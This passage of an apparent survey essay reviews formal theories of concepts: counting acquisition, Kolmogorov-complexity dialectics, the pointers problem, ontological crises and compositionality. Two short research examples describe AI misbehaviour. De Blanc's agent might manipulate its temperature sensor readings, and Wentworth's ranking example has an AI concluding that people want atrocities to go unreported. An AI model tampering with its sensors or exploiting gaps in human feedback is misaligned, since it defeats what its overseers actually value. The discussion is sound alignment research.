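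Children in the United States can recite the number words soon after they turn two, but take another year and a half or more to understand what counting is for. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that the list starts out as a row of placeholders, with no more meaning than "a, b, c, d". Meanwhile the child learns what "one", "two" and "three" mean by matching them to mental models of small sets. Eventually she notices that when she counts three things, she stops at the word she already uses for three. She then aligns the order of the words with the order of the sets, and concludes that each word means one more than the word before it. Before this she had no way to represent exactly seven, because her models of small sets stop at three or four and her sense of approximate number can't tell ten from eleven.

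The counting program described earlier makes the same sudden shift, but Carey thinks it learns quite differently from a child. The program starts with concepts of sets of one, two, three and four, along with a powerful logic, and searches through more than 11,000 combinations of them.

She also cites a parrot, Alex, who could use the words "one" to "six" for sets of those sizes although nobody had taught him to count. His trainer, Irene Pepperberg, taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody had told him what size of set either word referred to, but the first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he gave the right word. He later picked out sets of seven or eight correctly in 11 of 12 trials. Alex is only one bird, but he can't have learned "seven" by testing guesses against sets labelled with that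 word.

Fodor's defenders can still say that "each word means one more than the last" is a hypothesis that the child or the parrot must already have been able to state. The philosopher Georges Rey argues that children already possess every concept they could ever come to use, and that learning only makes some of these available. Carey answers that this is true but trivial, since nobody denies that people had the potential to acquire the concepts they acquired. She concedes that she would give up the claim that counting increases children's expressive power if infants turn out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers. Her account would still explain how children come to use numbers, which seems the more interesting question.

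### Naming what one could already say

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't increase a mind's expressive power in principle. If concepts are computations, and a mind can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, it can already express every concept. But real minds have little memory, so learning can greatly increase what they can express in practice. Suppose a mind can combine only five symbols at once. It can't directly form a concept that takes six, but if it names two useful groups of three, it can express that concept with two symbols. If it names groups of five, five names cover 25 of the original symbols, and five names for groups of those names cover 125.

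They also suggest treating possession of a concept as a matter of degree. Let T be the number of bits needed to specify the concept from scratch, and R the number that the learner still has to get from outside. The degree of possession is T − R. They illustrate this with word processors used to produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of these. If the program also has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the typist only has to supply their order, which takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. Both programs can produce the same texts. Fodor's argument shows that a learner can already express any concept it will later learn, but most people who ask whether a concept is innate want to know how much of the information needed to specify it is built in.

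### The vocabulary gap

Systems that build libraries of program routines already name and reuse what they find. But Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that theories of concepts as compression leave a *vocabulary gap*. Such theories explain how to choose the shortest description in a given language, but not how a learner with limited computing power invents the terms that would make later descriptions shorter.

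Cao and Yang set two conditions for a useful new term. Defining it must cost less than it saves across a whole family of tasks, and it must bring some tasks within reach that the learner could not solve before. For example, suppose a language has ten symbols and the learner can try about a million programs, enough for every program of up to six symbols. A task that requires running a six-symbol routine twice is out of reach, because there are a trillion programs of twelve symbols. If the learner finds the routine in an easier task and names it, the solution is one of only 121 two-symbol programs. (Taken literally, the two conditions are too strict. An unsolvable task counts as infinitely long, so the first condition fails unless the new term makes every task in the family solvable. The saving should presumably cover only tasks that were solvable already.)

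How serious the gap is depends on what counts as a new term. Library-learning systems have already closed it within their own domains if a new term can be any name for a combination of old ones, and the remaining task is to extend this to more domains. If a new term must be impossible to state in the old ones, Fodor's argument rules it out for people as well as machines. Cao and Yang seem to mean the weaker version, since they count the library-building program DreamCoder as a limited success.

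They see a deeper problem, which they call the *verifier gap*, in judging which new terms to keep. The concept of entropy proved useful through theories that nobody could have stated without it. A learner that keeps only the terms that shorten its current descriptions might therefore discard its best ones.

### Concepts that must fit together

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, tries to describe how an agent revises the concepts it has. The theory is based on Kolmogorov complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. A set of strings x1, …, xn is a *determination* if each string can be recovered from the rest:

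K(xi | all the others) ≈ 0 for every i,

where ≈ ignores terms that grow only as fast as the logarithm of the complexities involved. XOR is the simplest example of the pattern, so a relation that has no natural latent and no perfect condensation is the model for how concepts fit together in this theory.

Suppose an agent divides its whole record of experience, E, into two concepts, P1 and P2. In this theory, a concept is a string that contains everything in its part of the record. The three strings must form a determination, so any two of them yield the third.

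That rule alone allows absurd divisions. Suppose E is 1,000 random bits, P1 is another 1,000 random bits, and P2 is the XOR of the two, position by position. Any two of these strings yield the third, but neither P1 nor P2 by itself reveals anything about E. To exclude such cases, Hu defines the *excess information* of a division as

Δ = K(P1) + K(P2) − K(E).

In the random example, Δ is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits. Splitting the record into first and second halves gives an excess of about zero. In general, the excess is the information the two concepts share plus the information in them that is not in the record.

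When one bird in ten wears a ring, excess information favours *ringed* over the artificial feature *white if and only if ringed*, as does a code that must record each feature separately. For 1,000 birds, dividing the record into colour and ring has no excess, while dividing it into colour and the artificial feature has an excess of 531 bits. If half the birds wore rings, neither division would have any excess, so the theory would give no reason to prefer either feature.

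The measure also gives the agent no reason to divide its record, because putting everything in P1 and leaving P2 empty has no excess either. Hu answers that an agent with limited computing power will often find a shorter description of some piece by using a separate concept. The number of concepts then depends on how much computing power the agent has. Condensation provides a better reason for dividing information, since most questions need only part of it.

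### How a boundary moves

When a new piece of experience, X, arrives, the agent can add it to either concept. Let P1′ and P2′ be the enlarged versions. Adding X to P1 is better if

K(P1′) + K(P2) < K(P1) + K(P2′).

If X is equally easy to pick out of either enlarged concept, this reduces to

K(X | P1) < K(X | P2).

The piece goes to whichever concept allows the shorter description of it, and Hu describes the concepts as competing to explain new experience.

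Pluto is an example, with invented numbers. Let P1 be what astronomers have recorded about planets, P2 what they have recorded about smaller bodies, and X the record of Pluto's size, orbit and composition. When astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930, they knew of nothing similar beyond Neptune, so X might have taken 100 bits to describe given P1 and 120 given P2. From the 1990s they found many icy bodies with comparable orbits. If X then took only 60 bits given P2, it should move from P1 to P2, although nothing about Pluto or the planets had changed.

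Concepts can also merge. Greek astronomers for a time had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, both of which are Venus. If each concept contains what an astronomer needs to predict the star's appearances, both contain the orbit of Venus. The orbit is then described twice, so the excess is at least the length of one description. Merging the two concepts removes this excess.

Not every regrouping is possible. In Hu's example, B = Z × A and D = Z + C, modulo a large prime. The string Z forms one determination with A and B, and another with C and D. But for suitable choices of A, C and Z, no string forms one determination with A and C and another with B and D. An agent might then be unable to redraw a boundary without adding a lot of information that was not in its experience.

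### Sending a concept as a seed

Suppose two people are watching the same video of a cat. One can point to the cat in the first frame, and the other can follow it through the rest without anyone listing the pixels. Hu models the pointing as a pair of short strings, or *seeds*, S1 and S2, one for each side of the division. The receiver looks for the division of E that minimizes

K(P1 | S1) + K(P2 | S2).

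The seeds for a division must together be at least as long as its excess information. To see why, note that the receiver could always put everything in P1, which costs at most K(E), so the best division costs no more than that. Each concept takes no more bits than its seed plus what is left to describe once the seed is known. Adding these up gives

K(P1) + K(P2) ≤ K(S1) + K(S2) + K(E),

and subtracting K(E) from both sides gives the result. In the example of the 1,000 birds, no seeds shorter than 531 bits in total could lead a receiver to the division into colour and the artificial feature. This would explain why concepts that people can teach with a few examples tend to be natural ones, though low excess doesn't guarantee that a short seed exists.

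### What nobody can compute

An agent can show that K(P1) is at most 500 by finding a 500-bit program that outputs P1, but it has no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. The agent can therefore confirm that some strings form a determination by finding the short programs that connect them. It can't generally confirm that the excess is small, because the formula subtracts K(E), so the agent would need to know that the record itself has no description much shorter than the shortest one it has found.

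It can still compare two divisions of the same record, since K(E) cancels, but only by the best descriptions it has found so far, so a better compression method might reverse the result. For Venus, the excess was there from the start, but nobody could detect it until they found that one orbit accounted for both stars.

The theory doesn't determine which compression method to use, so in practice someone has to choose one. A very simple method describes each group by a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. With that method, the competition becomes *k-means*, a clustering method that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre. Two agents with different compression methods could grow different concepts from the same seed.

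### Goals about things one can't observe

Revising a concept matters more when an agent has a goal that involves it. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people mostly value latent variables in their models of the world. For example, they want other people to be happy, including people they will never meet, and don't just want to believe that those people are happy. Happiness is a latent variable because it isn't part of anyone's raw sense data.

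An AI system trying to help someone achieve such a goal will repeat the person's mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may not contain the variables they care about. The *pointers problem* is to say which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in one's own model. Some of these variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, have no counterpart.

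Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system could conclude that people want genocides to go unreported.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

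The same problem arises for a single agent that replaces its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms. Giving the agent a goal about its sensor readings would avoid this, but the readings are only a stand-in for what its designers care about, and the agent might manipulate them.

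De Blanc proposes a method for models with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action leads from one state to another with some probability, and each state produces observations with some probability. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. The method also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and chooses both so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible:

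- Going from new to old with φ, taking an action in the old model and returning with ψ should give nearly the same result as taking the action in the new model, and vice versa.
- Corresponding states should produce nearly the same observations.

KL divergence measures how far the maps fall short of this.

In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best map the method found, and how it affects the agent's goal and another goal that gives more utility to positions further right.

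| New position | Old position it maps to | "Stand at the right end" | "The further right, the better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal carries over as one would hope. The other goal keeps its order but not its even spacing, because a step in the middle of the corridor is now worth half as much as a step at either end. An agent that weighed such steps against other considerations could change its behaviour because of how the map happened to stretch the corridor.

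De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges it is too slow for large models. With a million states in each model, φ alone would have a trillion entries. Even for the corridor, the search sometimes produced worse maps, and the result in the table was the best of ten attempts. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

The method has a more basic weakness when states differ in value but not in anything the agent can observe or change. Suppose the old model includes a ghost that is either always happy or always sad, with no effect on anything else, and the agent wants it to be happy. If the new model has the same two states under different names, the method cannot determine which is which. Matching *happy* with *sad* fits as well as matching *happy* with *happy*, but it reverses the goal. If the new model has no ghost, the best map divides its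 one state equally between *happy* and *sad*. The goal then gives every outcome the same value and no longer affects what the agent does, which is probably the right result.

### Which goals a translation can save

The guaranteed translation between natural latents helps with some of these cases. Temperature is approximately a natural latent between separate regions of a gas, so an agent with a goal about temperature could switch to quantum physics without losing that goal, even if the new model doesn't include atoms.

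But the theorem behind this applies only to observations on which the old and new models agree, and agents usually change models because the new one makes better predictions.

The theorem also covers only latents that can be worked out from the observations. Suppose a person is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, and her face and voice each give the wrong impression one time in ten, independently. Whether she is happy is then one bit, and each observation leaves 0.47 bits of it uncertain. The theorem guarantees only that another agent's latent leaves no more than 0.94 bits uncertain, which is a very weak guarantee. Observing her for several weeks would reduce the uncertainty. But people also care about the happiness of strangers whom neither agent ever encounters and the fate of people who disappeared without trace, which no observations will reveal.

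Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, considers what happens if depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another rather than a hidden cause of its symptoms. A system that modelled all the links between these problems might have no variable for depression. This case may be less difficult than it looks, because depression is still approximately a natural latent if different groups of symptoms each reveal whether someone is depressed and this accounts for most of the connection between the groups.

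Demski doubts that a good translation always exists. When none does, he would rather have a helper recognize this than use the best translation available. He suggests that the helper should use whatever model the person believes tracks the truth best, as people already do when they defer to a psychiatrist who understands depression better than they do. The expert's model doesn't have to contain the patient's concepts, but the patient must still judge who is an expert.

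Even this may not be enough when a concept turns out to refer to nothing. Demski imagines people who are honest and hard-working because they want to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values without the belief in ghosts, abandon every value that depended on that belief, or try to work out which values they would have had without it. Someone could predict which they would choose, but they might not trust their first reaction, and might want time and help to think before anyone acted on it.

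## How the frameworks compare on the work that concepts do

The theories aim to explain different things, so they are hard to rank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listing the demands on a theory of concepts helps, partly because it shows which demands a theory does not address. Meeting one demand can also make another harder to meet. For example, a philosopher who takes concepts to be abstract objects outside space and time has to explain how anyone could possess one.

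### Thirteen operations

In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) proposes judging mathematical languages by what they let an agent do with its concepts. Shani identifies thirteen operations that recur in research on animals, people and AI, without claiming the list is complete, and assesses how well ten languages support each of them. One of the ten is category theory, which is a branch of mathematics about structure-preserving maps, not about categories of things.

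| Operation | Example | Languages that support it naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Picking out the stripes that zebras share | Information theory, logic, algebra, category theory |
| Analogy | Horse is to zebra as dog is to wolf | Geometry, category theory |
| Categorization | Classing a new animal as a zebra | Geometry, graphs |
| Communication | Evoking the same concept in a listener with the word "zebra" | Information theory, game theory |
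| Composition | Building *zebra* from *horse* and *stripes* | Logic, algebra, category theory |
| Contextualization | Understanding "zebra crossing" | Probability, dynamical systems |
| Discrimination | Telling a zebra from a horse | Geometry, information theory, logic |
| Generalization | Recognizing an unfamiliar subspecies | Probability, optimization |
| Grounding | Linking the concept to the sight and smell of zebras | Probability |
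| Inference | Concluding that a zebra eats plants | Logic |
| Learning | Acquiring the concept from picture books or zoo visits | Geometry, probability, information theory, dynamical systems, optimization |
| Revision | Finding out that the striped okapi is not a zebra | Probability, dynamical systems |
| Similarity | Judging zebras closer to horses than to giraffes | Geometry |

None of the formal languages naturally supports more than five of the thirteen functions of concepts. Shani divides the languages into those that describe a concept's own content (geometry, probability and information theory), those that describe its relations to other concepts (logic, graphs, algebra and category theory), and those that describe how concepts arise and change (dynamical systems, optimization and game theory). Shani calls for hybrids that treat content, relation and process as equally basic.

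The marks alone don't show that a hybrid needs all three, because geometry, probability, information theory and logic together cover every operation without a process language. No three languages would be enough, since similarity needs geometry, grounding needs probability, inference needs logic, and none of those naturally supports communication. But listing four languages side by side does not produce one theory in which they work together.

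An operation counts as naturally supported if it corresponds to a standard object or construction in the language, as similarity corresponds to distance in geometry. It gets a middle mark if it can be derived from standard structures, and the lowest mark if it requires something from outside the language. An operation with the lowest mark may still be possible.

Shani explains each mark, but some could reasonably have been different. Logic gets the lowest mark for revision because classical logic can't naturally handle evidence that contradicts a concept, but logicians have developed systems for revising beliefs. Dynamical systems, which describe states that change over time, get the highest mark. Yet Shani notes that someone has to interpret the changing state as a revised concept, and that interpretation seems to come from outside the framework.

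The list also provides little guidance on which concepts an agent should have. An agent whose basic colour concept is *grue* can compose it with other concepts, communicate it and generalize from it as easily as another agent can with *green*. A language could support all thirteen operations without giving a reason to prefer either concept.

### Nine methods on the same human categories

Shani tested nine of the languages on categorization, leaving out game theory. The test used the human categories from the earlier comparison of people with language models. Each method sorted the items into groups. If a method allowed the number of groups to be chosen, Shani set it to the number of human categories. *Matched accuracy* is the proportion of items in the right group after pairing the groups with the human categories in the way that maximizes this proportion.

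The methods used a language model's representations of the words as points in a space, lists of features that things have, and WordNet, a hand-built network of words with links such as "is a kind of".

| Language | Method | Data | Trained on human categories? | Matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Classifier trained to minimize its errors | Word representations | Yes | 0.833 |
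| Probability | A bell-shaped distribution for each category | Word representations | Yes | 0.801 |
| Geometry | k-means clustering | Word representations | No | 0.607 |
| Logic | Rules about necessary and sufficient features | Feature lists | Yes | 0.560 |
| Graphs | Clustering by the number of links between words | WordNet | No | 0.552 |
| Dynamical systems | Clustering by distances averaged over the model's training | Word representations | No | 0.541 |
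| Information theory | Information bottleneck | Word representations and WordNet | No | 0.538 |
| Algebra | Clustering by distance in a concept lattice | Feature lists | No | 0.394 |
| Category theory | Clustering words with similar patterns of links | WordNet | No | 0.249 |

Shani warns against reading these results as a ranking. Three methods learned from the human categories of other items, and this training seems to matter a great deal. Among methods that used only word representations, the two with this training scored at least 0.80, while the best without it scored 0.607. The methods also covered different sets of items, from 952 items for word representations down to 569 for the concept lattice.

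Each language was also represented by just one method. The category-theoretic method used the same network as the graph method but ignored which word was at each point and compared only the patterns of links. Its low score is evidence against that procedure but not against every use of category theory.

Shani notes that geometry and graphs, the two languages marked as naturally supporting categorization, did best among the methods that had no human categories to learn from. This is weak evidence that the marks are right, because the graph method beat the dynamical one by only 0.011, or about ten items in a thousand, and had the advantage of a network that people had already organized by kind.

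The methods differed most in how they classified the word "crowbar". People class a crowbar as a carpenter's tool, but four methods that used word representations grouped it with birds. The language model splits words into pieces, and Shani averaged the representations of the pieces, so "crowbar" ended up near "crow". The two words had a similarity of 0.735, where 1 is a perfect match, while no other tool had a similarity to "crowbar" above 0.32. Nine of the ten words nearest to "crowbar" were birds.

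The four methods agreed because they shared one flawed representation, so their results were not independent evidence. The methods that used feature lists grouped the crowbar with weapons, which is also wrong but at least reflects something about crowbars.

### Lattices, distances, constraints and transformations

Otsuka's 2024 survey classifies theories by mathematical structure rather than by operations. It covers concept lattices, similarity spaces, and two other structures.

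One framework treats a concept as a constraint on how features can go together. Lotze, who objected to treating *red juicy food* as a concept, argued that the features of a concept depend on one another. For example, an animal's way of breathing has to suit its way of moving. If people's heights largely determined their weights, everyone would lie near a curve on a chart of height and weight, and most of the chart would be empty. Mathematicians call such curves, and their counterparts with more dimensions, *manifolds*. A neural network that has learned a manifold of faces can gradually change a face with glasses into one without them.

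The other structure is a *group*, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. A representation φ is *invariant* under a transformation g if

φ(g(x)) = φ(x)

for every object or image x. For example, a representation of whose face is in a picture should stay the same when the face turns, while a representation of where the face is looking should change with it.

Groups also suggest a way to separate features. If a disc's size and brightness can each change without the other, each should have its own coordinate. But this doesn't settle the earlier disagreement between Alice and Bob, whose coordinates for the disc differ by a rotation. One can also move along either of Bob's axes without moving along the other, so the group of all changes divides just as well along his axes as along hers, and someone still has to decide which transformations are basic.

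Shani classes both lattices and groups as algebra and gives algebra the lowest mark for learning. Yet the convolutional neural networks that Otsuka describes learn from data, and they use a group of shifts to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image. A single mark for a branch of mathematics can therefore obscure large differences between the theories that use it.

Otsuka is interested in combining the structures rather than grading them. For instance, some researchers represent words as boxes in a space, so that the box for *dog* can lie inside the box for *animal*. The boxes form a hierarchy, like a concept lattice, but also have positions and distances between them.

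It is not obvious that a single theory should do everything. Otsuka points out that concepts fitted very closely to existing data may predict new data badly, so the best concepts for description can differ from the best ones for prediction. The philosopher Edouard Machery notes that no current psychological theory explains all the known phenomena, and argues that the word "concept" covers several different kinds of mental structure. Psychologists have moved some way towards this view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they debated whether concepts are prototypes, remembered examples or theories, and gradually came to accept all three.

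### Six questions for each theory

The next table compares the main formal theories on existence, uniqueness, purpose, revision, composition and computing cost.

| Theory | Does a suitable concept always exist? | Is it unique? | Where do purposes enter? | Revision | Composition | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and description length | Yes, among the hypotheses considered | Only for a given prior or language, and ties are possible | Mainly the choice of what to predict | Evidence shifts belief, and libraries add terms | Good for rules and programs | Exact search is often impractical |
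| Formal concept analysis | Yes | One lattice for each table, but often too many concepts | Choice of attributes | New attributes come from outside | Good for combinations that have members | Number of concepts can grow exponentially |
| Conceptual spaces | Yes | Several designs may be equally good | Weights and design aims | Prototypes, weights or dimensions can change | Regions can overlap, but typicality is a problem | Low for sorting once the prototypes are known |
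| Natural latents | No | Yes, apart from labels, if exact | Choice of variables | Translation guarantee needs matching predictions | Little account | Ignored |
| Condensation | No, if it must be perfect | Yes, for what each group of variables shares | Choice of questions | New questions can divide old latents | Latents combine, but without a general rule | Ignored |
| Decision accounts | Yes | Not across different tasks | Payoffs | Agents refine concepts or learn new ones for new tasks | Agents can overlay distinctions | Partly included, but the best abstraction is hard to find |

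Natural latents and condensation make the strongest claims about uniqueness, but neither works in cases like the XOR example. This limitation seems acceptable in a theory of shared concepts, but serious in a theory of all the concepts an agent needs.

Revising a similarity space may involve more than adjusting weights. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe learning processes that transform the space of features itself. Such a transformation changes which things are similar and can produce new concepts, so they offer it as an answer to Fodor's puzzle.

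### Pet fish

*Compositionality* is the principle that people understand a complex expression by way of its parts. *A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations* (2013) gives a main argument for it, which is that people understand an unlimited number of phrases despite having limited memories. Prototypes seem to violate this principle. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) summarizes Fodor's argument that a typical pet is furry and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is neither.

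In 1981, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used the example of a pet fish to argue against *fuzzy sets*, in which membership comes in degrees. Coecke and Lewis (2015), in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon*, illustrate the problem with numbers. Suppose a goldfish has a typicality of 0.5 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. The usual rule for "and" takes the lower of the two values, so its typicality as a pet fish would also be 0.5. But people consider a goldfish a very typical pet fish, at perhaps 0.9.

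Coecke and Lewis solve this by treating "pet" as an adjective that modifies "fish". In one of their examples, each animal has weights for six attributes, such as *scaly* and *lives in a house*. They build the adjective by adding up the weights of a dog, a cat and a goldfish, and then multiply the result by the weights for *fish*, one attribute at a time. The product is zero for *fluffy* because fish have a weight of zero for it, and zero for *lives in the sea* because all three pets have a weight of zero for it. The goldfish then has a similarity of 0.94 to *pet fish*, compared with 0.73 to *pet* and 0.60 to *fish*.

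Much of this success comes from including the goldfish among the pets. Building the adjective from only the dog and the cat removes *scaly* too, and lowers the goldfish's similarity to *pet fish* to 0.60. So the example shows how grammar can combine what an agent knows about pets and fish, but not how an agent that had met only furry pets could work out what a pet fish is like.

Ordinary probability can also produce the effect, although Shani rates it lowest on composition. If ten pets in a hundred are fish and eight of those are goldfish, goldfish make up 8% of pets but 80% of pet fish. There is no paradox if typicality depends on how common something is within a category. But the agent has to remember more than a prototype, because it needs to pick out the fish among the pets.

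Formal concept analysis works similarly. If every pet fish in the table lives in a tank, the combined concept includes *lives in a tank*, even though most pets and most fish don't. But the theory has trouble with combinations that nobody has encountered. Shani gives the example of a zebra tea party, a new thought that people can easily form. If the table contains no such party, the combination has no members, and all combinations without members become the same concept.

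*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) distinguishes the properties that a combined concept keeps from those it gains or loses. A peeled apple, for example, is no longer red. Multiplying the two concepts' weights can remove a property, but it can't add one that has a weight of zero in either concept. People know that a peeled apple soon turns brown because they know something about apples and air, and neither *peeled* nor *apple* has to include this knowledge as an attribute.

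Combining concepts is easier when their effects don't interact much. Brady and colleagues prove that their limits on interaction, which help a learner separate concepts, also help it handle new combinations of them. If f is the brightness of a point on the wall lit by the two lamps in the earlier example, then

f(on, on) = f(on, off) + f(off, on) − f(off, off),

so someone who has seen the other three combinations can predict the fourth. The same formula fails for the two switches on the staircase. With 1 for light and 0 for darkness, it predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 when both switches are up, but the light is off.

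Condensation allows latents to combine in any way that reconstructs the answers. Demski has said that the theory doesn't yet explain grammar-like phenomena, and a simple example shows why. Suppose the given variables are an object's colour, shape and name. Colour and shape are independent, each has ten equally likely values, and each of the hundred combinations has a different name. A perfect condensation files the colour under the colour and name variables, and the shape under the shape and name variables.

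In one language, each of the hundred names is a colour word followed by a shape word, so a dictionary needs only 20 entries. In another, the hundred names have nothing in common, so a dictionary needs 100. Condensation gives both languages the same score, because the score counts only information the agent is uncertain about, and the agent already knows the dictionary.

The version of condensation based on program length could distinguish the languages, because the dictionary has to go in some notebook. In *Condensation*, Demski describes a notebook tagged with every question, which can contain instructions for the clerks on how to use the other notebooks together. A rule for joining colour words to shape words would belong there, and would take up less space than a hundred separate names.
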